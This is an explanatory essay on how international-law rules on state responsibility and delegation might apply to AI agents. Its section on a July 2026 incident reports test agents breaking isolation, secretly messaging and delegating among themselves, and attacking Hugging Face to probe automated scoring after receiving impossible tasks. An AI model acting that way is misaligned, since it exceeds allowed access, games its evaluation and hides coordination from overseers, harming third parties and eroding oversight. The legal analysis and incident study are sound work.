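# What International Law in Other Fields Can Teach AI Governance About Control, Delegation and Responsibility

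## The control problem in AI and the tools of international law

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in dealing with one another. Much of it concerns activities that governments do not carry out themselves. Armed groups, military contractors, shipowners, satellite companies and reactor operators can cause damage across a border, and over the past century states have worked out rules about who must supervise them, who is responsible for them and who must pay for the damage. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same questions. Private companies build the most capable systems, the systems increasingly act with little human instruction, and in 2026 some of them broke into another company's computers. Diplomats and lawyers who want rules for AI have begun to look to the older fields for examples to follow, but it is unclear which would work for a technology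 that changes within months.

### The chain of delegation

A principal delegates by giving another actor authority to decide or act on its behalf. With AI, this happens in several steps. A state licenses a company to develop AI or, more often, just allows it to. The company trains and runs a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A user, who may be a person, a firm or a ministry, then gives the system a task and the means to carry it out, such as access to an email account or a payment card. A system that uses tools to work through many steps with little human instruction is called an AI agent.

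Control can fail at each of these links. A government may not know what a company is building, may lack staff able to judge it, or may prefer not to interfere. Chesterman observes in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that states outside the European Union have hesitated to pass new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump gathered leading executives to sign an agreement that dealt mainly with self-regulation, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

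The company's control over its own system is also incomplete. Developers shape a model's behaviour indirectly, through training, and cannot be sure what it will do in untested situations. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and do not promptly stop.

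Users add risks when they grant an agent more access than a task needs, word an instruction badly or intend harm. An agent may also pass work to other agents that the user did not choose.

When a human contractor exceeds instructions, a court can hold the contractor liable. An AI agent has no legal personality and no assets, so the law has to decide who further up the chain of delegation is responsible. This is complicated at the top of the chain, because a state that merely tolerates a company has not, strictly speaking, delegated anything to it.

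### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack was not part of their assigned tasks, and the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized this and joined in anyway.

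Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for another way to get a passing score. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The agents also delegated work to one another. One became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments between agents. The recipients often handed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. The attack began on 11 July and wound down on 12 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended. The investigators do not know why so many ended when they did. According to Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation whose researcher took part in the investigation, OpenAI has also described unsanctioned message boards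 during training since May, and a compromise of its own infrastructure that lasted beyond 13 July.

OpenAI ran the agents on several models, including an internal one, for its own purposes and with no outside customer. A government that inspects only AI products on the market would therefore have had little to inspect.

Such an event becomes a matter for international law when it crosses a border. Suppose that a private company in State A is testing a large number of AI agents on its own computers. Without being told to, the agents leave the test environment and enter servers in State B, where they copy data and interrupt a service that people depend on. The company needs several days to stop them. State A's government did not order the test and did not know about it. State B wants the intrusion to end, an explanation, compensation and some assurance that it will not happen again.

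### Treaties, custom and soft law

What State B can demand depends first on what State A has accepted. A treaty is a written agreement between states. Signing one usually only signals support. A state takes on the obligations when it ratifies the treaty, which must also have entered into force, normally after a set number of ratifications. Custom is unwritten law that forms when states generally act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it, and it can bind states that never signed anything. New customary rules usually take years to settle, and there is little state practice specific to AI agents so far, so State B would have to rely on older, more general rules.

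Soft law consists of agreed standards that are not legally binding but that states expect one another to follow. Most international texts on AI are soft law. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". According to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, 91 countries and international organisations have endorsed the summit's declaration, which is also voluntary. Governments can agree on such texts quickly, and companies can sign them too. State B could cite one to embarrass State A, but could not sue to enforce it.

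A treaty binds the states and international organisations that join it. Companies are not parties, so their governments have to apply treaty obligations to them through national licences, inspections and penalties. Even the treaties that make shipowners and reactor operators pay for accidents depend on national laws and courts. In the hypothetical, State B can take its complaint to State A. It can also prosecute or sue the company under its own law, but the company's staff, computers and money are all in State A.

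Governments can choose how to bridge that gap. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has drawn up a convention on AI under which each party must address the risks from private companies but may decide how. The declarations in Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show three different approaches. Norway undertook to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. The European Union will do so through its existing AI Act. Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures", which could be extensive or minimal.

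Duties also differ in what counts as a breach. An obligation of result requires a definite outcome. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had to destroy their stockpiles by a deadline, and a sincere attempt was not enough. An obligation of conduct requires only a serious effort to achieve an outcome. In 2007, the International Court of Justice read the duty to prevent genocide this way in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia.

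State B's claim would depend on which kind of promise State A had made. If State A had guaranteed that no AI system on its territory would enter computers abroad, the intrusion alone would put it in breach. If it had promised only to try to prevent such intrusions, State B would have to show that State A neglected something it could reasonably have done. Few governments are likely to guarantee the behaviour of AI systems when the systems' own makers cannot. They can more easily promise results they control, such as passing a licensing law or forwarding an incident report within a set number of days.

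### The objection that international law is too state-centred

Some scholars doubt that a legal system built around states can govern AI. Figueroa (2025), in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argues that international law targets states when a handful of corporations hold the power over AI. These corporations often have more resources than the countries in which they operate, and they can have data labelled in one country, test in another and sell in many more. Domestic law also tends to protect them through contract terms, trade secrecy and limits on liability. A treaty that leaves enforcement to states therefore puts the heaviest burden on the states least equipped to carry it, and Figueroa expects the result to remain mostly aspirational.

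Chesterman reaches a similar diagnosis from within international law. He argues that the division between public and private power matters more than the rivalry between East and West or the gap between North and South. By 2022, industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked, although the underlying research began in publicly funded universities. The actors with the leverage to govern AI often have less interest in doing so than others do.

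This description is hard to dispute, but its implications for treaties are less clear. Private firms also own most merchant ships and operate most satellites, and treaties govern both by binding the state that registers the ship or authorises the launch. Treaties can therefore govern private firms through states, but they fail when the state cannot or will not supervise the company. For frontier AI, unwillingness looks like the greater danger, because the leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China, which have ample expertise and strong reasons not to slow their own firms. Figueroa's point about weak enforcement applies more to countries where people only use the systems, and State B may well be one of them. Figueroa still expects international law to be one part of the solution.

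### Negotiations in late 2026

The Council of Europe's convention is the most advanced attempt at binding rules, but it is not yet in force. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and that was still the only ratification in late October. The 21 signatories include the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. The convention focuses on protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not on the kind of problem the July incident raised, and Figueroa finds no new mechanism for managing AI risks in its 36 articles.

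Governments addressed loss of control more directly on 21 September, when Norway and Finland published a declaration backed by leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. TheText (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026) urges companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

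Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested exploring a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention sets out principles and institutions first and leaves most detailed duties to later agreements, as the UN convention on climate change did. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan named two possible models for a new institution, the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and thought it too late to call for a halt. Garekar also describes the Norwegian and Finnish declaration as a call for binding oversight, but the declaration does not use the word "binding".

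Unusually, companies signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November alongside governments. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, with OpenAI and Hugging Face among the companies. Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which would cover a test like the one in July. Governments recognised a need for legal frameworks that clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". This is almost exactly State B's problem, but the signatories did not say how they would solve it. They promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate".

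UN Secretary-General António Guterres then urged states, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants there also wanted shared regional pools of computing power for poorer countries. During consultations for one of the summer's AI meetings, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A safety treaty that does nothing to improve access may therefore struggle to attract parties.

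Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to rally states behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The proposed Manchester Compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) points out that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, but neither signed the September declaration or the Paris one. China's own proposals include a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, described in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), which argues for a system centred on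 the UN.

### What another field can teach

Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because their makers had to answer for them, and that AI should meet the same standard, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Such comparisons are common, and researchers have developed the nuclear one in the most detail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language studies that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI. The studies fall into four groups, covering the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

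Studies differ on how much carries over to AI. Many studies of institutions discuss the IAEA as a model, though most of these also stress its limits. The work on domestic safety is more optimistic. One of its recommendations is that developers should have to show in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold.

Critics reply that nuclear weapons and AI differ too much. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is hard to detect. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. Hiroshima left little doubt about what an atomic bomb could do, but no event has produced comparable agreement about AI. AI also develops faster and less predictably.

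Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful. Concepts from nuclear history, such as deterrence, help analysts say precisely where AI is different. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and proposals that lock in one country's lead in AI may meet the same response. Hatz thinks that even learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. Ambitious plans are also easier to discuss now because statesmen once seriously considered such sweeping ones.

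This is a good defence of studying the history, but it is less help to a government deciding whether to copy a particular mechanism, because whether the copy works does depend on how closely AI resembles the original case. The choice of studies may also make the analogy look slightly stronger than it is. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so an author who concluded that the nuclear case had nothing to offer would probably not appear among the 43.

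A comparison for a single mechanism has to be more specific. It should establish what problem the mechanism solved in its original field, what conditions made it work there, whether AI meets those conditions, and how quickly the mechanism operates.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, addressed the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. According to one study in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no comparable understanding about AI. Chips and software would also be harder for inspectors to trace than uranium. The conditions behind the treaty are therefore a poor match for those around AI, though a government might still borrow a part of the treaty that does not depend on them.

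Speed needs separate attention because a mechanism that fits AI well can still arrive too late. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bomb. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Council of Europe's convention had been open for signature for 22 months and had one ratification. How quickly a mechanism can act once it is in place also matters. A treaty that took ten years to negotiate may still allow an inspector to act within a day, and response time is what matters to State B, which already has intruders in its servers.

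## When a state answers for the agents it acts through

State B can hold State A responsible for the intrusion only if the law attributes it to State A, which means treating the conduct of the person or group who carried it out as State A's own. The main rules on attribution are in the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but the UN General Assembly took note of them that December and commended them to governments (Tams 2002). Courts treat most of them as a statement of customary international law, so they matter even to states that have joined no treaty on AI.

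### Attribution, breach and intent

Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. State B has to prove both, so even if it shows that a government ministry ran the AI agents, it still has to name an obligation that their conduct breached. A failure to act can also be a breach. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice found Albania responsible because it must have known about mines in its waters and had not warned other states.

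A state can generally be responsible without having meant any harm. Attribution determines only who acted. Whether the actor's state of mind matters depends on the obligation, and many obligations do not mention it. Genocide is an exception because the treaty prohibiting it defines it by an intent to destroy a group.

This makes the rules easier to apply to AI. In most disputes a court would not have to decide whether a machine can intend anything, and a government could not avoid attribution just by showing that the agents' behaviour had surprised everyone.

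### Officials, public powers and disobedience

Article 4 attributes to a state the conduct of all its organs, from the cabinet and the courts down to a local police officer. A federal state is responsible even when its constitution gives the relevant power to a regional government. In 1999 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to do everything it could to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, although the governor of Arizona held the power to do so. A state also cannot avoid responsibility by denying official status to a body that in fact acts as one of its organs.

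Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise public authority, such as a private security firm that guards a prison. The Commission also describes a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts as the state's conduct but whose ticket sales do not. The state need not own the company or have controlled what it did. But the category is narrow, because the law must specifically grant public authority, and permission to carry on a regulated business is not enough. A company whose AI agents decided visa applications for a government would probably fall under Article 5 for those decisions, but one that only held a licence to train AI models would not.

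Under Article 7, the state answers for these organs and bodies even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In the leading case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen named Caire and, when that failed, took him to their barracks and shot him dead. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that came with it. In 1898, the Spanish government had justified such a rule on the ground that, without it, there would usually be no practical way to prove whether an official had acted on orders. A state does not answer for what its officials do purely as private individuals.

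These rules apply readily to an AI agent run by a ministry or an army. Either is a state organ, so what it does through the agent is the state's conduct under Article 4, and under Article 7 the state cannot excuse itself by showing that the agent ignored its instructions. The exception for private conduct would seldom help the state, because an AI agent has no private capacity. It works with the computers, passwords and permissions that the state organ gave it, much as the Mexican officers used their barracks. The case would be harder if the agent copied itself to a stranger's servers and kept operating there.

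Many governments will rent or buy models from private developers, but they should still be responsible for what those models do on their behalf. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2023) that acquiring a military AI system is itself an act of the state, and that the state has a duty to test whether the system can comply with the state's international obligations. A state that buys a system without testing it can therefore be in breach before anyone has used it.

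### How much control over a private group is enough

Private conduct is not normally attributable to a state. Article 8 makes an exception for people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct another state complains about. International courts have disagreed about how much control is required.

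The strict test comes from Nicaragua's case against the United States, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua argued that this made the United States responsible for all the contras' violations of the laws of war. The Court held the United States responsible only for its own support and for operations in which it had taken a direct part, because it found that the contras could have committed the other violations without American control. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which those violations occurred.

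The looser test comes from the criminal trial of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged before the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia with crimes committed in 1992. Some of the charges applied only in an international armed conflict, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of the government in Belgrade. In 1999 the tribunal's Appeals Chamber held that overall control was enough. Belgrade had to help plan and supervise military operations, as well as provide money and equipment, but it did not have to direct each operation. The evidence was strong because the Bosnian Serb army had grown out of the Yugoslav army, shared many of its officers and still relied on Belgrade to pay them.

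In 2007 the International Court of Justice considered the same army and backer in Bosnia and Herzegovina's genocide case against Serbia. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys after taking Srebrenica in July 1995. The Court accepted that Belgrade had given the army considerable military and financial support, but found that members of the army's command had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade or effective control by it. The massacre was therefore not attributable to Serbia, although Serbia had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide. The Court thought that overall control might be a suitable test for classifying a conflict, but that it was too broad for determining state responsibility.

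Overall control requires evidence of the state's relationship with the group as a whole, while effective control requires evidence of its role in a particular operation. The International Law Commission had already noted in 2001 that the tribunal was deciding individual criminal guilt and how to classify a war, whereas the Nicaragua case concerned the responsibility of a state. State B should therefore expect to be judged by effective control, the stricter test.

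The difference would matter if State A had financed or equipped a private company whose AI agents broke into State B's servers:

| State A's involvement | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the company money, chips or electricity | Not attributable | Not attributable |
| It also helps plan and supervise the company's hacking in general | Not attributable without control of this intrusion | Probably attributable, if the test extends to companies |
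| It orders this intrusion or directs how it unfolds | Attributable | Attributable |

The middle row is uncertain because the Appeals Chamber designed the looser test for organised armed groups with a chain of command. For individuals and loosely organised groups, it still required specific instructions or public approval afterwards. A company has a hierarchy but is not an armed group, and its managers may not have ordered the agents to attack.

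Owning shares in the company would not be enough to make the state responsible either. The Commission cites an arbitration in which Iran's state-owned oil company had seized property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. A government that buys a stake in an AI developer therefore does not become responsible for everything the developer's agents do, but it would be responsible for a particular intrusion if it used its stake to obtain it.

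Suppose instead that State A hires the company to test the defences of State A's own networks, and the agents also enter State B's. The instruction was lawful, and the Commission says that a state giving lawful instructions to private persons does not generally assume the risk that those persons will carry them out unlawfully. State A's responsibility would depend on whether the intrusion was incidental to the job or clearly went beyond it. But if State A was in effective control of the operation, it would be responsible even though the agents had ignored a particular instruction.

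### Approval after the event

Under Article 11, private conduct also becomes the state's if the state later "acknowledges and adopts" it, but only to the extent that it does so. The best-known example began in November 1979, when militants occupied the US embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice did not attribute the initial seizure to Iran, but it found that Iran had failed to protect the embassy. The Court attributed the militants' conduct to Iran once Iran's leaders had endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it.

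State A might adopt an AI intrusion in a similar way. If its intelligence service learned of the agents in State B's servers and ordered the company to keep them there, State B could invoke Article 11 for the continuing operation and Article 8 for what the agents did on those orders. If a minister only praised the company's technical skill, that would probably not count as adoption, and silence would be even weaker evidence of it.

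### Whether an act of state needs a human being

So far, the analysis has assumed that a machine's conduct can be a state's conduct. The Commission's commentary on Article 2 casts some doubt on this. The Commission explains that a state cannot act by itself, so every act of state must involve "some action or omission" by people. The drafters were probably not thinking of software, and scholars now disagree about what the sentence means for AI.

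Boutin treats human conduct as a real requirement and looks for the conduct that contributed to the violation. Where a soldier uses image recognition only as a visual aid, that conduct is the soldier's. An air defence system in automatic mode leaves its operator almost no time to intervene, so the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy the system and set the limits within which it can fire. Systems that recommend targets fall in between. If an operator formally approves each target but has no real means of judging it, the conduct of those who chose the system matters more. Boutin concludes that military AI creates no gap in state responsibility. For future systems that behave beyond human control, however, the link to a person might become too weak. The state could perhaps still answer for such a system under Article 8, but Boutin is wary of this because it would treat the machine as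 an independent agent.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reaches a similar result without relying on causation. In Pacholska's example, an automated weapon guards a military base near a front line. Villagers fleeing an attack at night approach the base with machetes they carry for protection, and they don't heed the warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander authorises fire. Firing on the villagers may not breach the laws of war if the mistake was honest and reasonable, and the same would be true if an AI system had supplied the wrong information.

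In the other version, a fully autonomous weapon fires without any such check. Pacholska considers this a breach and attributes it to the state because the commander, a state organ, chose to use the weapon. But resting the case on the commander's wrongdoing may be unfair if the weapon had passed its legal review and then malfunctioned in conditions like those of its tests. Pacholska therefore proposes treating fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state and attributing their conduct to it directly, but acknowledges that this would be new law.

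*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, quotes Haataja's argument that it is not difficult to regard autonomous software as an "entity", a word that Article 5 and the commentaries already use. An entity in this sense needs no separate status in domestic law. The paper also argues from the text that the Commission required only "some" human action. Someone normally deploys an agent, configures it and gives it a goal, and that may be enough.

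Other writers do see a gap. Castel and Castel, whom Pacholska cites, argue that a state does not answer for fully autonomous machines that it does not directly and effectively control. Gupta, in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), argues that the words "organ", "entity" and "group" were meant to identify the people behind the conduct. On this view, Article 7 covers a commander who exceeds orders but not a machine that does so. Gupta also criticises Boutin for relying on causation, which the Commission deliberately left out of attribution, and for absolving the state when a system is fully autonomous. In the second criticism, Gupta overlooks the route to attribution that Boutin offers, if reluctantly, through Article 8. Gupta thinks the existing rules are adequate for today's systems. For later systems, Gupta would rely on states' duties to prevent harm.

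For the systems that governments use now, the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because nearly everyone agrees that an official's decision to deploy an agent can be a basis for attributing the agent's conduct to the state. This would probably hold even for a group of agents that handed work to one another, like the one in July, because people started the chain by launching a test.

But the choice of theory could affect what State B has to prove. If the agent's own conduct counts as State A's, State B can point to the intrusion itself. If only the official's decision counts, State A can reply that launching a carefully designed test broke no rule. State B would then have to show that the decision was careless, and the dispute would be about State A's precautions rather than the intrusion. Direct attribution is therefore better for the injured state. The Commission's wording can be read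 to allow it, but no international court has yet decided the point.

### Treaty-following AI and legal personality

*Treaty-Following AI* discusses attribution as part of a proposal that states design their AI agents to carry out instructions loyally, except where an action would violate a particular treaty. Two rivals could agree, for example, that their agents must not attack each other's power grids. The treaty would bind only the states, but they would build their agents to consult its text and refuse to carry out such attacks. Each government would then have some assurance about the other's agents without having to watch everything they do.

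The agents' legal status matters because a capable agent looking for loopholes on its government's behalf might reason that the treaty binds states, that it is neither a state nor a state's representative, and that it is therefore free to act. The paper considers four ways to close this loophole and to make sure that a state answers when an agent breaks the treaty anyway.

States could negotiate a special liability regime for AI, as they did for space objects. This would be clear but slow. They could also give AI agents international legal personality, which means rights or duties of their own under international law. International organisations have this, and individuals have it to some extent. A more modest step would be to give agents legal personality only within a country's own law, as some countries have done for ships and temples, and to designate them as state organs or as bodies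 with public authority. Articles 4, 5 and 7 would then apply to them in the usual way. The last option, and the paper's preferred one, is to give agents no personality and count what they do as the conduct of the state that deploys them.

The paper rejects international personality for agents partly because it would be a large step. The bodies that have it, such as international organisations and the Holy See, ultimately act through people, and international law generally denies it even to corporations. The more serious objection is that personality would separate the agent from its state. A government that had promised to keep its agents within a treaty could say that another legal person had broken the treaty, which would defeat the purpose of the promise. Negotiators would also have to decide whether agents should be parties. State B would gain little, because its claim would be against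 an entity with no money.

This reasoning is persuasive, but the preferred option still needs a rule of attribution, and the paper offers several of uneven strength. One is that an agent depends so completely on the state's computing power that it is in effect a state organ. Another is that the state has effective control under Article 8 because it can switch the agent off. This second argument is weakest when the state loses control of the agent, which is when it is most needed. The International Law Commission excludes from attribution conduct that has escaped the state's direction or control, and an off switch that nobody uses in time is doubtful evidence of control. The paper acknowledges this tension and argues that power over an agent's computing infrastructure is a different but valid kind of control.

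Article 11 might also work if states can adopt their agents' conduct in advance, which the paper leaves open. For agents that a government runs itself, Article 4 is safer because, together with Article 7, it makes the state responsible even if the agent disobeys. A clause in the treaty that names the agents covered and makes each state responsible for its own would be safest.

The technical side of the proposal is less certain. *Treaty-Following AI* describes current agents as too brittle and unreliable to implement it directly. A model's written reasoning may not reveal how it reached a conclusion, and an agent skilled in law could produce justifications that human lawyers cannot see through. The proposal also focuses on agents that states deploy, but private companies run most advanced agents.

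### The hypothetical with a state laboratory

Suppose the agents in State B's servers belong to a laboratory inside State A's defence ministry. Because the laboratory is part of a ministry, Article 4 attributes its conduct to State A. State A may reply that it told the agents to stay in the test environment, but under Article 7 that instruction is irrelevant to attribution. It may also say that it meant no harm, but this matters only if State B relies on a rule that requires intent. If State A argues that no human entered State B's servers, State B can answer that State A's officials designed and launched the test and supplied the computers.

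State B must still prove a breach. Governments disagree about whether entering a foreign computer without permission is enough to violate sovereignty, but State B's case is stronger because the intrusion interrupted a service that people depend on. If State B succeeds, it will get most of what it wanted, because State A must end the intrusion, repair the damage and, if the circumstances require it, offer assurances that it will not happen again.

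The laboratory's legal form could complicate the claim. Under international law, it doesn't matter how a government divides itself into departments and agencies, even if each has its own legal personality. But if State A had set up the laboratory as a state-owned commercial company, State B would have to show that the company was exercising public authority or that State A had directed or controlled the operation.

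### The hypothetical with a private company

Suppose that a private company ran the same test, as in the original case. The company is not an organ of State A, and having its headquarters there does not make it one. It was testing its own product, so it was not exercising public authority under Article 5, even if it needed a government licence. Article 7 does not apply, because it covers only those who already act for the state in an official capacity. Article 8 does not apply either, because State A did not know about the test and therefore gave no instructions and had no control over it. Article 11 would apply only if State A later adopted the intrusion as its own. Unless it does, the intrusion cannot be attributed to State A, although the agents, the servers and the damage are the same as before.

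State B might get a different result if it found a contract with State A's intelligence service, evidence that officials helped choose the targets, or an order to leave the agents running. A real incident may leave no such evidence. OpenAI's July test had no outside customer, so a claimant would have struggled to link it to any government.

States could also agree on a different result in advance, since more specific rules between them override the Articles. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that a treaty could make each party responsible for violations by any AI agent operating from its territory. State B would then need no evidence of instructions or control. But few governments are likely to give such a guarantee. Without one, State B has to base its claim on State A's own conduct, in particular any failure to supervise the company.

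## How delegators limit and recall the powers they give

Rules of attribution determine who is responsible after a delegate causes harm. To avoid that responsibility, a state must keep its delegates within their instructions from the start. Governments have tried to do this with international organisations, allied armies, peacekeepers and security companies, and their record helps show which controls might work on an AI agent.

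### Why delegates drift

Political scientists study delegation with principal-agent theory, borrowed largely from economics. In this theory, a "principal" grants authority to an "agent", which can be any delegate, such as a UN body or a general. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) stresses that the principal must be able to take back the authority it grants. The delegate may shirk, making less effort than the principal wants, or shift policy towards its own preferences. It can do either because it has its own interests and usually knows more about its work than the principal does.

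To keep a delegate from departing from its wishes, a principal can choose one it trusts, write a narrow mandate, demand regular reports, set an expiry date, control the budget or recall the delegate. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, describe most of these tools and explain why states sometimes give them up. States often delegate because they cannot work out every detail themselves, which makes a precise mandate hard to write. A tightly controlled delegate is also less credible as a neutral judge. When Iran and the United States set up a tribunal to settle claims between them, they put money aside in advance to make it as independent as possible.

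A delegate with a broad mandate is not always free to use it. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish discretion, which the principal deliberately grants, from autonomy, which is the freedom to act that remains after all the controls. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but constant pressure from the United States and other governments left them little autonomy.

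Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, studied 16 UN institutions to find when such bodies drift from what their member states want. Drift is hard to observe directly, so they looked at how member states reacted, for example by cutting a budget or creating a committee to monitor the staff. Staffing rules that favoured the institution led to drift when combined with either wide access to outside parties or both extensive powers and a vague mandate. Control over staff therefore seems to matter a great deal, and a vague mandate is most dangerous in combination with other weaknesses.

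Heldt and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is flawed because states also cut budgets for other reasons. In one of their examples, the United States stopped paying its contributions to UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, after UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011. They count this as drift by the delegate, but many other member states supported the admission, and a delegate with many principals can appear disobedient to one of them while doing what most of them want.

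*The Myth of International Delegation* (Guzman and Landsidle, 2008) argues that the danger of runaway organisations is overstated, because states very rarely give up meaningful sovereign powers and set careful limits when they do. *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos, 2008) found that almost half of all international agreements delegate something. The two findings are compatible because the most commonly delegated power is settling disputes, and a state can let an arbitrator decide a dispute without giving up much else.

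### Resolution 678 and who holds the veto

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The UN Security Council can make an otherwise illegal use of force lawful, and on 29 November it adopted Resolution 678 by twelve votes to two, with China abstaining. If Iraq did not comply with the Council's demands by 15 January 1991, the resolution authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to enforce them and also to "restore international peace and security in the area".

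The Council set a start date for this authority but no end date. It asked the states concerned to keep it "regularly informed", without saying how often or in what detail. The next day, a Los Angeles Times commentary (1990) warned that Washington's interpretation of the phrase about peace and security would be the hardest to predict.

A coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait within weeks, and in April 1991 the Council set the terms of a formal cease-fire, including disarmament under inspection. The United States and Britain later argued that a serious breach of those terms would revive the authority to use force. They used this argument to justify air strikes in December 1998 and the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, more than twelve years after the Council had first authorized force.

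Lobel and Ratner (1999), in *Bypassing the Security Council*, had already rejected the argument. They pointed out that the cease-fire took effect when Iraq accepted its terms, before it had carried them out. The Council had also refused an American draft that would have let coalition states use all necessary means to guarantee Kuwait's border. This is good evidence that most members thought the authority had ended in 1991. But the Council had never said so explicitly, and no court could settle the matter.

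The missing end date mattered because each of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto a resolution. In March 2003 the United States and Britain sought a new one but withdrew their draft after France and Russia opposed it. If the other members had instead tried to cancel Resolution 678, the United States and Britain could have vetoed that. The open-ended design therefore let the states that wanted to fight keep the resolution in force with their vetoes, which the war's opponents could not override with their own. Lawyers call this a reverse veto. MERIP (1995), a research group on the Middle East, described the same problem with the sanctions on Iraq. The conditions for lifting them were so ambiguous that any permanent member could keep them in place.

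Many later mandates lapse unless the Council renews them. The Council authorized a French force in Rwanda for two months in 1994 and the NATO-led force in Bosnia for about a year in 1995. A permanent member can end such an operation by vetoing its renewal, which gives it leverage in negotiations. In June 2002 the United States vetoed an extension for the missions in Bosnia because the text did not protect American personnel from prosecution before the International Criminal Court, according to the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015). The Council extended the missions for short periods until July, when it granted a one-year exemption.

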